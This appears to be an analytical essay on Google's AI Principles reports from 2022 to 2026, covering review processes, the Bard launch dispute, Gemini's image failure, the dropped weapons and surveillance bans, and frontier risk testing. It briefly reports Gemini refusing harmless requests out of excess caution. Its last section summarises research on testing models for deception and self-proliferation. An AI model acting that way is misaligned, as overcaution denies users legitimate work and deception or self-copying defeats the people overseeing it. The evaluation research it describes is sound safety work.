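In 2022, the central reviewers adopted a risk assessment framework, which is the closest thing to a general standard. Google defined risk as the magnitude of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency. Inherent risk is the risk before any safeguards. Reviewers also had to consider the harm of not launching, since a product might solve a problem that would otherwise continue.

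Google's own illustration is software that helps specialists to diagnose disease, but it gave no numbers. The following ones are invented. Suppose a tool screens 10,000 patients a year and misses the disease in 0.2 percent of them, and that reviewers score each missed case as 50 units of harm. The inherent risk is:

50 × 0.002 × 10,000 = 1,000 units a year

Now suppose that specialists check the tool's results and catch three quarters of its mistakes. Missed patients fall from 20 to 5, and the risk falls from 1,000 units to 250. Without the tool, too few patients see a specialist and 40 go undiagnosed. Not launching would therefore do 2,000 units of harm, so the calculation clearly favours a launch.

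But totals may not show who is harmed. Suppose one patient in ten belongs to a minority that was rare in the training data, and 16 of the tool's 20 mistakes affect this group. After the specialists' checks, 4 minority patients still go undiagnosed. If the 40 undiagnosed cases without the tool were spread evenly, 4 of them would also have been in the minority. The tool would therefore not benefit this group, while missed cases among everyone else would fall from 36 to 1. Reviewers would have to notice this separately, under the Principle on unfair bias.

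Counting the harm of not launching is reasonable, particularly in medicine. But product teams have more reason to exaggerate this harm than any other part of the calculation, because they believe their products solve problems. Google wrote that the framework would help develop "clearer standards of acceptable risk", but it did not publish the standards, a scoring scale or a completed calculation that outsiders could check.

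### Surveillance

Google also piloted a separate framework for applying its ban on some kinds of surveillance. With help from BSR, which had assessed its celebrity recognition tool, Google settled on four minimum conditions: legitimacy, legality, necessity and proportionality. Reviewers then worked through three steps:

1. They looked at the end use, such as whether the surveillance was targeted or indiscriminate, and whether it took place at home, at work or in public.
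2. They looked at the user, who might be a government, a company or an individual. Google noted that some government surveillance might be more acceptable in an emergency such as the COVID-19 pandemic.
3. They chose safeguards, such as a contract that requires the customer to blur faces, or an independent organisation to monitor use.

The four conditions give reviewers grounds to refuse a project, but the three steps lead towards safeguards, and none defines when a safeguard is not enough. This is a significant change to what Google had presented as a ban. Google's only example was Dynamic World, a dataset that uses satellite images to show how land is used, for instance as forest or farmland. That is an easy case, and a police force's request to search video of a protest would have been a better test.

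### The move to the compliance office

In 2022 Google moved its Responsible Innovation team into its Office of Compliance and Integrity. It called the move a milestone that would centralise governance across its products. It also aligned the new risk framework with the office's methods and with expected laws in the US and the EU.

The move could have strengthened the reviewers, because a compliance office normally deals with rules that staff have to follow. It could also have narrowed their work to upcoming legal requirements, which might not cover questions such as whether to publish a method for copying voices. Google reported no change in the team's powers, and in the 2022 report it still only "encouraged" employees to take part in AI Principles reviews.

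## 2023 and early 2024: the generative AI report and how it compares with events

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within months Google was adding generative AI (which produces new text, images or sound on request) to most of its main products. In May 2023 alone it announced more than 25 AI products and features. The yearly report Google prepared at the end of 2023 deals mainly with how the company applied its AI Principles to this work.

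Doshi (2023), in *Written statement of Tulsee Doshi, Google*, told a US Senate forum in November 2023 that the company shares "a detailed report" every year on its risk assessments and ethics reviews, and listed the four editions from 2019 to 2022. Google was therefore offering the series to legislators as evidence of its practices, so it seems fair to hold the 2023 edition to a higher standard than an advertisement.

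### Reviews of every generative AI project

Google wrote that it conducts AI Principles reviews "for all generative AI projects", with particular attention to fields such as health, finance, education and surveillance. A year earlier, it had only encouraged employees to take part in these reviews. It reported more than 500 reviews in 2023, over twice as many as in 2022.

Because the claim covers "all" projects, anyone at the company who had worked on an unreviewed one could easily refute it. But Google didn't define "project" or say what a review must include at minimum. A feature that drafts emails might count as its own project or as part of an older one, and a review might mean weeks of discussion with ethicists or an hour spent filling out a form.

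Employees had described a looser system that spring. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg story published by Insurance Journal, cites two employees who said that ethics reviews of products were "almost entirely voluntary". The exceptions were research papers, Google Cloud's products and customer deals, and research in sensitive areas such as biometrics. Both accounts can be right if Google made reviews compulsory later in 2023, and Doshi did tell the Senate forum that Google had recently expanded its reviews of early-stage work. Making reviews compulsory would have been an important reform, so it is odd that Google did not present it as one.

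Google was also making AI Principles reviews part of enterprise risk management, the system a large company uses to track legal, financial and operational risks. Google wrote that this system provides a foundation for "first-line reviews". The first line usually means the people who build and run a product, as opposed to the specialists who check their work. In a new pre-launch process, Google compared early designs with existing law, expected legislation, technical standards and the AI Principles.

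This approach lets a few specialists oversee many launches, but it works best for problems that are already documented. Google also stopped naming the bodies in charge, such as the Responsible Innovation team and the ATRC, and referred only to central teams and "senior-management oversight", so a new reader could not learn who had the power to stop a product.

The report is more concrete about content. Google listed what its generative products must not produce, including hate speech, phishing messages and help with obtaining dangerous goods. It allowed exceptions for material with educational, documentary, scientific or artistic value.

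### Universal Dubbing and other decisions

One decision in the 2023 report resembles the early cases. It concerns Universal Dubbing, which translates a video of someone speaking and alters the lip movements to match the new language. The same technology could make deepfakes. Google wrote that reviewers approved the service for research and education under "a strict gating process" that limited access to authorized partners. They approved it because research with the University of Arizona had shown that non-native English speakers learned a language faster from realistic dubbed video.

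Google had published the method for copying voices but withheld the model. This time it let outsiders it had chosen use the technology. *Being bold on AI means being responsible from the start* had already described this restriction in May 2023, when the service was called Universal Translator. Anyone could have noticed if Google had then put the service on general sale.

The evidence for the benefit is less clear. Google gave no figures in the yearly report. TechRadar's *YouTube could be getting a real-time translator in the future* describes a test in an online course created with Arizona State University, a different institution, and the reported benefit was that more students completed the course. Google may have run two studies, or it may have confused the details of one. The benefit was the whole reason for accepting the risk of deepfakes, so readers needed at least the size of the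 effect and the number of students.

Google also did not explain what would justify widening access. By 2026, Google's YouTube was testing a feature that matches speakers' lips to automatic dubs. The feature may be unrelated to Universal Dubbing, but a reader could not have predicted from the 2023 decision whether reviewers would accept it.

In 2022, Google was still blocking photorealistic faces in internal tests of Imagen. In the 2023 report, Google said it had weighed the risks of deepfakes and misinformation against the benefit to small businesses and creators, and had agreed to offer the technology "subject to strict testing and clear guardrails". It did not mention that this relaxed its earlier position. The reviewers might have agreed because of better filters, the invisible watermarks Google had developed for generated images, or competitors already offering the same thing.

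Google was more candid about Lookout, an app that describes pictures to blind people. The designers had to decide whether to mention the gender of someone in a photograph, which the model could easily get wrong. They left gender out of the captions but let the model guess if the user asked. Blind and non-binary testers found this useful and respectful. Google conceded that the model would still make mistakes, and that blind users would have to ask for details that sighted people get without effort.

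### The Bard system card

Google added an eight-page system card for Bard as an appendix. A system card covers a model as part of a product, together with the filters and other safeguards around it, unlike a model card. Google called the format a pilot and wrote the card for non-technical readers such as auditors, policymakers and journalists. The card covers Bard as of December 2023, when it used the Gemini Pro model.

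The report explains what Bard is for, what personal data it collects, and in broad terms how Google trained the model. According to Google, the AI Principles review led to more testing before launch, a warning to double-check answers, a button for checking them with Google Search, and ways to complain. Anyone who opened Bard could see the warning and the button, but these are easy fixes that leave users to catch the model's errors.

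The card contains no test scores. The closest thing to a result is a statement that Google's methods dealt with "a majority of identified text harm cases" without making the answers noticeably less helpful. If testers had identified 1,000 cases, that could leave 10 unresolved, or 499. Google also wrote that its trust and safety staff check whether the rates of unsafe answers "meet launch goals", but gave neither the rates nor the goals.

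Google refers readers to a separate technical paper on the Gemini models, which is a reasonable place to report results for the underlying model. Those results would not show how safe Bard was, because Google trained the model further for Bard and then added filters. The card would be of little use to an auditor, and a company that had tested its chatbot poorly could have published most of the same text.

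An easier passage to check in the main report describes how Google tested Bard for answers that might make people mistake it for a human, then restricted how Bard talks about itself. The report also lists "perceived sentience" among common risks, a year and a half after Blake Lemoine's claims about LaMDA, but again does not mention him.

### Two statements about launches

Google made its strongest claim about the effect of reviews in a passage on unfair bias, where it wrote that it releases generative AI products to the public "only after they have incorporated recommended or conditional mitigations". Mitigations are changes that reduce a risk, such as adding a filter, and conditional ones are presumably those that reviewers require before they approve a launch.

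An employee who knew of one product that launched without such changes would know the claim was false. Outsiders can't check it, because Google does not publish what its reviewers recommend. The "or" also leaves unclear whether a product needs every recommended change or only the required ones. The sentence appears in a passage on bias, so it may not cover other risks. The biggest gap is that a recommendation not to launch is not a mitigation, so Google could overrule that recommendation, add a disclaimer to the product, and still write this sentence truthfully.

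In the same sentence, Google wrote that it could not disclose some details of its fairness testing "for security reasons". As with its filters, this is partly reasonable. Security may explain why Google described its methods incompletely, though it did share some in 2023, including a paper on using AI to write varied test questions. But security doesn't explain why Google published no scores for Bard, since a table showing how often Bard stereotyped different groups would hardly help an attacker. Google had published a figure for gender errors in translation a year earlier.

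### The objections to launching Bard

Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023, although its yearly report gives the date as May in one place. The Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal draws on 18 current and former workers and on internal documents. When Google asked employees to try Bard shortly before the launch, one called it "a pathological liar". Another reported that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would have led to a crash. In February, nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message that called Bard "worse than useless" and asked Google not to launch it.

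How Google handled the formal review matters more than these complaints, which are normal before a launch. According to a New York Times story summarised in Business Insider's *Two Google employees tried to stop the company from launching Bard* (2023), two reviewers on the Responsible Innovation team wrote a risk evaluation that March recommending that Google block the release. The Times' sources said that Jen Gennai, who led the team, removed the recommendation and played down the risks.

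Gennai replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and escalated the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. She said they approved "a limited experimental launch" with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. She also told the Times that reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to proceed. A Google spokesperson said the company had released Bard "conservatively, with significant caution and limits".

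Gennai's reply contradicts the charge that she played down the risks, but not that she removed the recommendation. If reviewers had no say in whether to launch, removing it may have been correct procedure. The group she described resembles the ATRC, which had ruled in 2021 that no large language model should launch without a full review. So the dispute does not show that Google skipped the review or that the executives made the wrong decision. Some employees told Bloomberg that the safety checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

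The dispute does show how much Google can leave out of an accurate account. In the system card, Google wrote that its AI Principles team had reviewed Bard and that its recommendations had led to more testing before the first release. Google did not mention any opposition to the launch, although the press had reported the opposition more than half a year earlier and the report's introduction had promised "tough lessons learned". Doshi also told the Senate forum about the testing, in which hundreds of employees deliberately tried to make Bard break its rules, but did not mention the dispute. Anyone who relied on these two accounts would think that the reviewers had asked for improvements, got them and been satisfied.

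The 2022 report left open whether Google's chatbot technology had become safe enough to launch or Google had lowered its standard, and the press reports also help answer that question. In December 2022 Google's leaders declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. According to Insurance Journal, Gennai then told her team that some compromises might be necessary. Products still had to score 100 percent in categories such as child safety, but 80 or 85 percent might be enough for fairness, rather than 99. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), citing the New York Times, reported that Google had also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its assessments of potential harm.

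It is unclear how Google calculated these scores or whether Bard benefited from the lower one. But they are the kind of launch goals that Google left out of the system card. Without them, a reader of the 2023 report could not tell that Google was considering a lower bar for fairness, which would be easier for a product to meet.

### The break-up of the Responsible Innovation team

In early 2024, Gennai suddenly left the team that had reviewed Bard, and Google moved 90 percent of the team's staff into trust and safety, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. Google had moved the team into its compliance office two years earlier.

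Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, explained the wider reorganization to employees in *Building for our AI future* in April 2024. He did not name the team, but wrote that Google had "recently moved" some responsibility teams into trust and safety, where it was investing more in testing. Google was moving others from its research division to Google DeepMind, closer to the people who build the models. Pichai expected these changes to make accountability clearer, and added that Google was standardizing its launch requirements for AI features.

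This is consistent with the 2023 report, where Google wrote that it was working to "integrate and expand" its AI Principles work "across different functions". In hindsight, that phrase may describe the same plan. But few readers would have guessed from it that Google was about to break up the team that ran the reviews. A plainer sentence would have been more useful, even if Google had not settled the details.

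The break-up also does not prove that reviews became weaker. Trust and safety staff already tested products before launch, and they may find it easier to enforce a decision than a small group of ethicists did. However, a trust and safety department mostly checks whether a product produces prohibited content. The Responsible Innovation team had also considered whether Google should sell or publish a technology at all, and someone in the new structure would need the time and authority to keep doing so.

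### Gemini's images of people

In early February 2024, Google added image generation to Bard, which it soon renamed Gemini. Google wrote in the announcement, *Bard’s latest updates*, that it had designed the feature responsibly and "consistent with our AI Principles". It mentioned watermarks, limits on violent and sexual content, and filters to prevent pictures of named people.

About three weeks later, Google suspended the tool's ability to generate images of people. *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that the tool had sometimes declined to depict white people, and had produced women or people of colour when users asked for Vikings, Nazis or the Pope. Google's explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), gives two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people,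 for example when users asked for football players, but had not allowed for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

Gemini's image tool used Imagen 2, the successor to the model that Google had held back in 2022. The tuning behind the first fault looks like an attempt to correct the earlier model's bias towards lighter skin. If so, Google introduced the fault while trying to fix a real defect that the earlier researchers had found.

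The 2023 report's guardrails for realistic images were mainly a response to deepfakes and misinformation, and there is no sign that this failure involved deepfakes. But Google had also written that it reviewed every generative AI project, that it would test image tools strictly, and that its policies for Gemini covered factual accuracy. Ordinary users still found this fault within three weeks. If Google followed its rules here, the reviewers either did not ask for a picture of a historical figure or saw the results and accepted them. Otherwise, Google released the feature without a proper review. Neither Raghavan nor Pichai explained which happened. An inadequate review seems more likely than a missing one, so a reader can conclude little from the number of projects reviewed.

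One failure is not enough to estimate how often reviewers miss something, and embarrassing pictures are far from the worst harm AI could do. Albergotti regards the episode as a fixable technical error by a company in a hurry. He also published the memo in which Pichai called the responses "completely unacceptable" and promised "improved launch processes" and robust red teaming. Pichai would have had less reason to promise this if the existing process had been as rigorous as the yearly report suggested. Raghavan's short blog post is more informative about a failure than anything in the 2023 report, because he described what Google tried to do, what it overlooked and what it switched off.

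Google began letting Gemini generate images of people again in late August 2024, at first only in English and for paying users. Its announcement, *New in Gemini*, cited better evaluation sets, red-teaming exercises and "clear product principles", but included no test results for images of people. Google ruled out photorealistic images of identifiable people and any images of children, and warned that some images would still go wrong.

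## June 2024 to February 2025: a new format and the end of the banned-uses list

In June 2024, Google published *End-to-end responsibility*, a paper with a May cover date that replaced its yearly report. Google had still not restored Gemini's ability to generate images of people. In the introduction, Google promised "examples of learnings we've had in the first half of 2024", but it left out the image tool's failure, which was by far the most public of these.

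### The lifecycle paper

The earlier editions dealt mainly with the Principles and the reviews that applied them. The 2024 paper divides the work into four phases. Google studies risks in the research phase, and writes policies and builds safeguards in the design phase. The "govern" phase covers risk assessment, testing and monitoring, and the "share" phase covers publishing results and working with governments and other companies.

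Google didn't name any project it had refused, paused or restricted, or say how many reviews it had done. It also left out the list of banned uses. In the 2023 report, Google had printed the list and written that it published the Principles partly to "hold ourselves accountable". The list was still in force in mid-2024, and the paper links to the Principles several times, so Google may have left the list out only to save space.

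The paper is also vague about who decides. Google wrote that some product areas, such as Vertex AI, its cloud platform for building AI applications, had developed "their own specialized launch review processes". In 2021 it had described the committee that approves custom cloud deals, but now it wrote only that "teams at Google Cloud" make sure products fit the Principles. A section headed "Creating clearer accountability" describes the reorganization that broke up the Responsible Innovation team, but doesn't explain who had become accountable for what.

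The paper's most useful idea is that a model and a product built on it need separate assessments. The same model might help an artist in one product and predict natural disasters in another, so a safeguard that suits one may be wrong for the other. But the six common safeguards Google listed for products that use language models are modest, though it called the list incomplete. Two are warnings to users, two are channels for feedback, and one is a guide for developers. Only the sixth, age-appropriate limits on answers about risky subjects, changes what the product will tell people.

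### The February 2025 report

Google arranged its next report by the four functions of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, the voluntary US guidance: govern (set rules and responsibilities), map (identify risks), measure (test for them) and manage (reduce them). Google wrote in the blog post announcing the report that it was "now based on" the framework, but in the report itself Google made the weaker claim that its approach "reflects key concepts" in such guidelines. Google also called this the sixth annual report in the post, so it evidently does not count the 2024 paper among them.

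The new arrangement makes comparison easier because other companies use the same framework. Google also described some of its launch requirements more concretely than before. For example, an application that generates audiovisual content must include a robust way to mark that content as AI-generated, such as SynthID, Google's invisible watermark. A single unmarked product would show that this requirement was not being met. Later in the report, however, Google wrote that the output of its generative products "typically" carries a watermark. That sentence also covers text, which may explain the softer wording, but a reader cannot tell whether Google allows exceptions for video.

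The 2025 report gives decisions much less space. Under the heading "Leadership reviews", Google wrote that "executive reviewers with expertise in responsible AI" assess test results, safeguards and risks before they decide on a launch. Google did not name the group, say how many people belong to it, describe a case it had considered or identify any product the executives had stopped or delayed. By contrast, Google had disclosed in its 2021 report that one committee had twice judged credit scoring too risky, and in its 2022 report that the ATRC had put testing LaMDA ahead of a quick release.

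The NIST framework's "manage" function includes deciding whether a system's development or deployment should go ahead at all, so Google's chapter on that function could have included a refusal to build or release a system. The chapter instead covers filters, staged launches, watermarks and tools for other developers.

Of the five case studies, the two on AlphaFold 3 and NotebookLM come closest to the old accounts of reviews. The other three are not about decisions. The model card case study reprints the fields that Google researchers proposed in 2019, which include results broken down by demographic group, and notes that recent cards keep "some of the same categories". The SynthID case study explains that the detector can return "watermarked", "not watermarked" or "uncertain", and that its users can adjust the error rates, but gives no rates. The Gemma case study mostly lists types of tests.

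### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules and how they interact. This could speed up drug discovery, but it might also help someone make a biological weapon. Google says its staff consulted more than 50 outside experts during development, in fields such as DNA synthesis, virology and national security. Google and outside experts also assessed the likelihood and impact of possible risks and benefits, comparing AlphaFold 3 with resources scientists already had, such as other AI tools for biology and the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures. A council of senior Google experts then reviewed the assessment and gave "further feedback".

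Comparing the model with existing resources is sensible, because what matters is how much it adds to what a malicious person can already do. But the report does not give the result of that comparison. Readers learn how many experts Google asked, but not which risks they found most serious, whether they disagreed or what Google changed as a result. It is also unclear whether the council could have stopped the release or only given feedback.

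When Google launched AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, outside scientists could use it only through a website that Google controls. In November Google released the code and began giving academic researchers the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, on request. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without Google being able to monitor its use. Google had withheld the models in its early speech and deepfake cases, so it had either made an exception for AlphaFold 3 or changed its rule. The report mentions the website and the open code and weights in one sentence, as two ways to get access, and does not explain the decision to release the weights. It links to a separate biosecurity document, but that document dates from May, six months before the weights came out.

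Google also misnamed one of its biosecurity partners. It listed the "U.K. National Threat Initiative", but the link leads to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which is American. The error suggests that the biosecurity staff did not check the final text, but it isn't evidence about the quality of the assessment.

### NotebookLM

Google presented the launch of NotebookLM, a research and writing assistant, as an example of managing risk in stages. The team that built the product tested it first, followed by a wider group of colleagues. Then 50 trusted testers recorded their experiences in a diary study. Google next opened a waitlist for people in the United States, and later made the product available in more than 200 countries and territories. The last two stages Google lists, a pilot for businesses and a paid subscription with higher usage limits, are ordinary steps in selling software.

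Google wrote that feedback helped the team "implement safety measures before expanding to larger audiences". It did not name any of the measures or any problems that testers found.

A group of 50 is useful for finding common faults but not rare ones. Suppose a fault affects 1 percent of users, and anyone affected would notice and report it. The chance that none of the 50 testers comes across it is:

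0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.60

So the trial would miss the fault about 60 percent of the time, and the fault would affect 10,000 people once a million used the product. That risk is a good reason to expand slowly, as Google did. But a company that cared only about bugs and overloaded servers would also expand slowly, so the case study is weak evidence of a safety process.

### The new AI Principles

Google announced the report on 4 February 2025, in the same blog post as a rewritten set of *AI Principles*. The 2018 version had seven objectives and four banned categories of use. The new version has three headings (bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress) and does not ban any uses.

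| Subject | 2018 text | February 2025 text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons | No weapons or other technologies made mainly to injure people | Not mentioned |
| Surveillance | No surveillance technology that violates internationally accepted norms | Not mentioned |
| International law and human rights | No technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | "Appropriate" oversight, due diligence and feedback mechanisms to align with these principles |
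| Benefits and risks | Proceed where likely benefits substantially exceed foreseeable risks; add safety constraints where there is a material risk of harm | Develop and deploy where likely benefits substantially outweigh foreseeable risks |
| Accountability to people | Opportunities for feedback, explanations and appeal; human direction and control | Human oversight and feedback mechanisms |

Google kept almost the same test for weighing benefits against risks but now applies it to everything. Under the 2018 text, a reviewer could reject a missile guidance system because it was a weapon, without estimating its benefits. Under the new text, the reviewer would have to argue that the benefits do not substantially outweigh the risks, and a customer who believes the missile will prevent a war could argue the opposite.

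Google replaced a limit on what it builds, based on international law, with a promise about its procedures. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) calls the new wording an "almost meaningless reference to human rights". That is harsh but mostly fair, because almost any company could claim that its due diligence is appropriate. The new wording also lists "user goals" alongside human rights as things to align with, without explaining what happens when they conflict. Google was clearer in the blog post, where it wrote that its work would "stay consistent with" widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. A reviewer could use that sentence to object to a project, but it is not part of the Principles.

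The old list banned surveillance only when it violated international norms, but several headlines, including Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), imply a ban on all surveillance. Google had also never ruled out working for armed forces. In the 2018 post that introduced the Principles, it wrote that it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

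### What Google told readers about the list

The February 2025 report does not mention that the list existed or that Google had removed it. In the foreword, Google wrote that its "updated AI Principles" reflect what it is learning as AI advances, and it used "updated" again in the conclusion. A reader who followed the link would have found only the new text. The report covers 2024, when the old Principles were in force all year, so it was the natural place for a last account of how Google had applied the four bans. In 2022, for example, Google was piloting a framework for deciding which surveillance to refuse, but the 2025 report does not mention it, so readers can't tell whether reviewers still use it.

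The blog post does not mention the removal either. Google added a note to its 2018 post, which still contains the old list, saying that it had "made updates" and linking to its website. Readers could compare the two texts to find the change, but Google did not say what it was.

The journalists Tiku and De Vynck made the comparison in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, using a copy in the Internet Archive to show that the list had still been online the previous Thursday. A Google spokesperson declined to answer their specific questions. When Love, Solon and Alba (2025) also asked about the missing passage for *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, a spokesperson sent them the blog post.

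People who relied on the report could easily miss the change. *Google Strengthens AI Governance With New Safety Measures* (Werner, 2025) summarized the report for BABL AI, a firm that audits AI systems, more than three weeks after the press covered the removal. The summary mentions red teaming, watermarks and Google's spending on AI education, but not the end of the bans.

On 19 February, US senators Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch complained to Pichai that the blog post "made no reference to the removal of these long-standing commitments", in a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2025). They asked Google to explain its reasons, to describe any AI products that could count as weapons, and to commit to consulting workers and affected communities before doing anything the 2018 text would have ruled out. Readers could have expected a yearly report on the Principles to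 contain these details.

### Google's reasons

James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed the blog post. They argue that since 2018 AI has gone from a niche research topic to a general-purpose technology that billions of people use. Governments and bodies such as the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization have since published their own frameworks. Manyika and Hassabis also think democracies should win the global competition for leadership in AI. They want companies and governments that share democratic values to build AI that "protects people, promotes global growth, and supports national security".

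The point about general-purpose technology has some merit. The 2018 ban on weapons depended on a technology's principal purpose, which makes sense for a targeting system but not for a language model that can summarize a legal contract or a list of targets. Manyika and Hassabis write that Google will consider whether a project needs custom research or relies on widely available technology, a factor similar to one in the 2018 text. The argument about democracies is also serious, because if a democratic country's armed forces are going to use AI anyway, one capable company's refusal may leave them with a worse system or a supplier that cares less about safety.

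But these are arguments for dropping or narrowing the ban on weapons, and they do not explain why Google also dropped its bans on surveillance that violates international norms and on technologies whose purpose contravenes human rights. Google could have kept both bans and still argued that democracies should lead because of their "respect for human rights."

Hassabis had previously wanted a much stricter rule. According to Time, when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the laboratory's leaders obtained a promise that nobody would ever use its technology for military or surveillance purposes. They hoped an independent ethics board would govern how Google used the technology, but the board met only once, and the AI Principles soon replaced it. For DeepMind's staff, the 2018 list was therefore already weaker than the 2014 promise.

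### The criticism

Human rights groups objected within two days. In Amnesty International's *Google’s Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025), the researcher Matt Mahmoudi warns that Google could now sell products for mass surveillance and drone strikes, as well as software that picks targets. He asks Google to restore the bans and governments to pass binding rules. Google's new text permits such sales but is not evidence that Google had made any.

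Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) argues that although outsiders could not tell how closely Google had followed the old Principles, its workers could at least cite them when they objected to a project. It also argues that voluntary guidelines cannot replace law, because Google could abandon its own prohibitions so suddenly. According to the senators' letter, current and former employees had also raised concerns about the new Principles.

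The point about workers also applies to the yearly reports. An employee who sees the company building a weapon can say it has broken a commitment such as "we will not build weapons", whether or not executives agree. It is much harder for an employee to show that the company has broken a commitment to proceed when benefits substantially outweigh risks, because executives make that judgment and can always say they weighed things differently.

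Before February 2025, Google could have used each yearly report to state that it had built nothing in the four banned categories, or to describe borderline cases. It now has no list to report against, so an honest report could leave out a weapons contract without contradicting the Principles. In 2018 Google called the Principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) calls them "north star standards" that guide Google's decisions. The newer description is more accurate, since the Principles now give direction without ruling out specific uses.

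### Military work and the 2026 report

Google's work for the US military grew within a year of the change. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Google a contract worth up to $200 million for advanced AI, and gave similar contracts to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. In December the department launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial AI, starting with Google's Gemini.

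The February 2026 report mentions none of this. In it, Google writes that it updated the Principles the previous year "to reflect our latest understanding of the opportunities and risks" of AI, again without mentioning the list. The report's closest reference to national security is a sentence about companies and governments using AI to advance innovation, scientific discovery and "security for all". Its main example of work with a government is a partnership with the United Kingdom on science, education and AI safety research, and it also describes flood warnings in Nigeria. Secrecy can't explain the omission, because the Defense Department had itself announced both the contract and the platform.

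A larger deal followed that spring. Fortune (2026) reports that Google agreed to let the military use its models in classified systems for "any lawful purpose". OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Anthropic was challenging the label in court when Fortune published the story in May. Google could therefore argue that refusing would have hurt the company, and that the military would have had other suppliers anyway.

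Google employees had tried to prevent the deal. In April they sent the company's leaders a letter opposing classified work, warning that harmful uses might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Quartz (2026) reports that more than 18 senior staff signed it, including some vice presidents. The signatories asked Google to disclose all its current defence contracts and to set up a permanent ethics board, including employees, to evaluate future military deals. SiliconANGLE (2026) connects the dispute with the change to the Principles a year earlier. After Google signed the deal, several employees criticized it publicly, including Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher, who wrote that he had "spent the last 2 months trying to prevent this".

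The 2018 list might not have blocked the agreement. Google could have argued that Gemini's principal purpose is not to injure anyone, and that it was supplying a general tool rather than a weapon. But "any lawful purpose" covers lawful weapons, and some surveillance that is legal in the United States may violate international norms. Google might not be able to find out how the military used Gemini on a classified network. Reviewers applying the 2018 list would have had to decide whether Google could accept those terms.

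## Frontier risks in the reports, from 2023 to 2026

Frontier risk first appears in Google's 2023 report, after four yearly reports without it. The closest Google had come before then was its 2021 ruling that no large language model should launch without a full review. The dangers described in the 2021 and 2022 reports were mainly unfair bias, misinformation, deepfakes and surveillance. By February 2026, Google was naming frontier risk as a particular focus in the report's foreword.

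### A rough measurement

One measure of the change is the share of each document's words that appear in sentences about dangerous capabilities, misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend), tests for either, or the Frontier Safety Framework. A wider measure adds sentences about the outside testers, review bodies and industry groups that deal with the most capable models. The figures below are estimates from a hand count that excludes web addresses and repeated quotations. Some sentences are hard to classify, so a difference of one percentage point is not meaningful.

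| Edition | All words | Words on frontier risk | Share | Share in the wider count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 report | About 11,000 | About 170 | 2% | 2% |
| June 2024 paper | About 4,500 | About 50 | 1% | 4% |
| February 2025 report | About 5,800 | About 130 | 2% | 3% |
| February 2026 report | About 6,000 | About 470 | 8% | 12% |

The count excludes the biosecurity assessment of AlphaFold 3 because AlphaFold 3 is a specialized model. Including the assessment would raise the 2025 share from about 2 percent to 5 percent.

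Nearly all the growth came in the latest edition. It is also the first to explain what a Critical Capability Level is, 21 months after Google DeepMind published the framework built on those levels.

### The 2023 paragraph and the paper behind it

The main passage in the 2023 report is a paragraph of about 100 words on evaluating models for "extreme risks". It comes from *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a May 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues at universities, research institutes and rival companies. They proposed two kinds of test for risks of harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

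Dangerous capability evaluations measure what a model can do. Shevlane and colleagues list nine capabilities to look for, including hacking, deception, help with acquiring weapons, and self-proliferation, in which a model copies itself to other computers and keeps itself running there. Alignment evaluations measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives users when it could gain from doing so.

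A model might be able to write an effective computer worm but refuse every request for one. Under the paper's rule of thumb, developers should assume that someone will misuse the model or that it will turn out to be misaligned, and so should still treat it as highly dangerous. This is cautious but sensible, because someone may find a way around the refusals, and good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

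Google's paragraph is mostly the paper's abstract with small changes, two of which matter. Shevlane and colleagues wrote that evaluations would become "critical for keeping policymakers and other stakeholders informed", as well as for decisions about training, deployment and security. Google kept the part about decisions and cut the part about keeping people informed, which was the part most relevant to a public report, though it may only have wanted a shorter paragraph. Google also described alignment evaluations as a way to identify "the potential for harmful outcomes", where the paper refers to a model's propensity to use its capabilities for harm. The new wording blurs the distinction between capability and propensity, since a dangerous capability also creates potential for harm.

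Google did not mention any results from such a test. It wrote that it had "begun to look ahead" and was assessing whether large models could help adversaries build cyber weapons. For its largest Gemini model, this work included "scoping new evaluation techniques" and joining the UK's Biosecurity Leadership Council. This claim is fairly modest and probably accurate. Google also reported that it had helped establish the Frontier Model Forum, which develops safety standards for the most capable models. It listed the Forum among "non-governmental organizations", which is true, though AI companies founded it.

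### June 2024: no mention of the framework

Google DeepMind dates the first version of the Frontier Safety Framework to 17 May 2024. The lifecycle paper, published the following month, does not name the framework, although it covers other news from that May, such as watermarks for AI-generated text.

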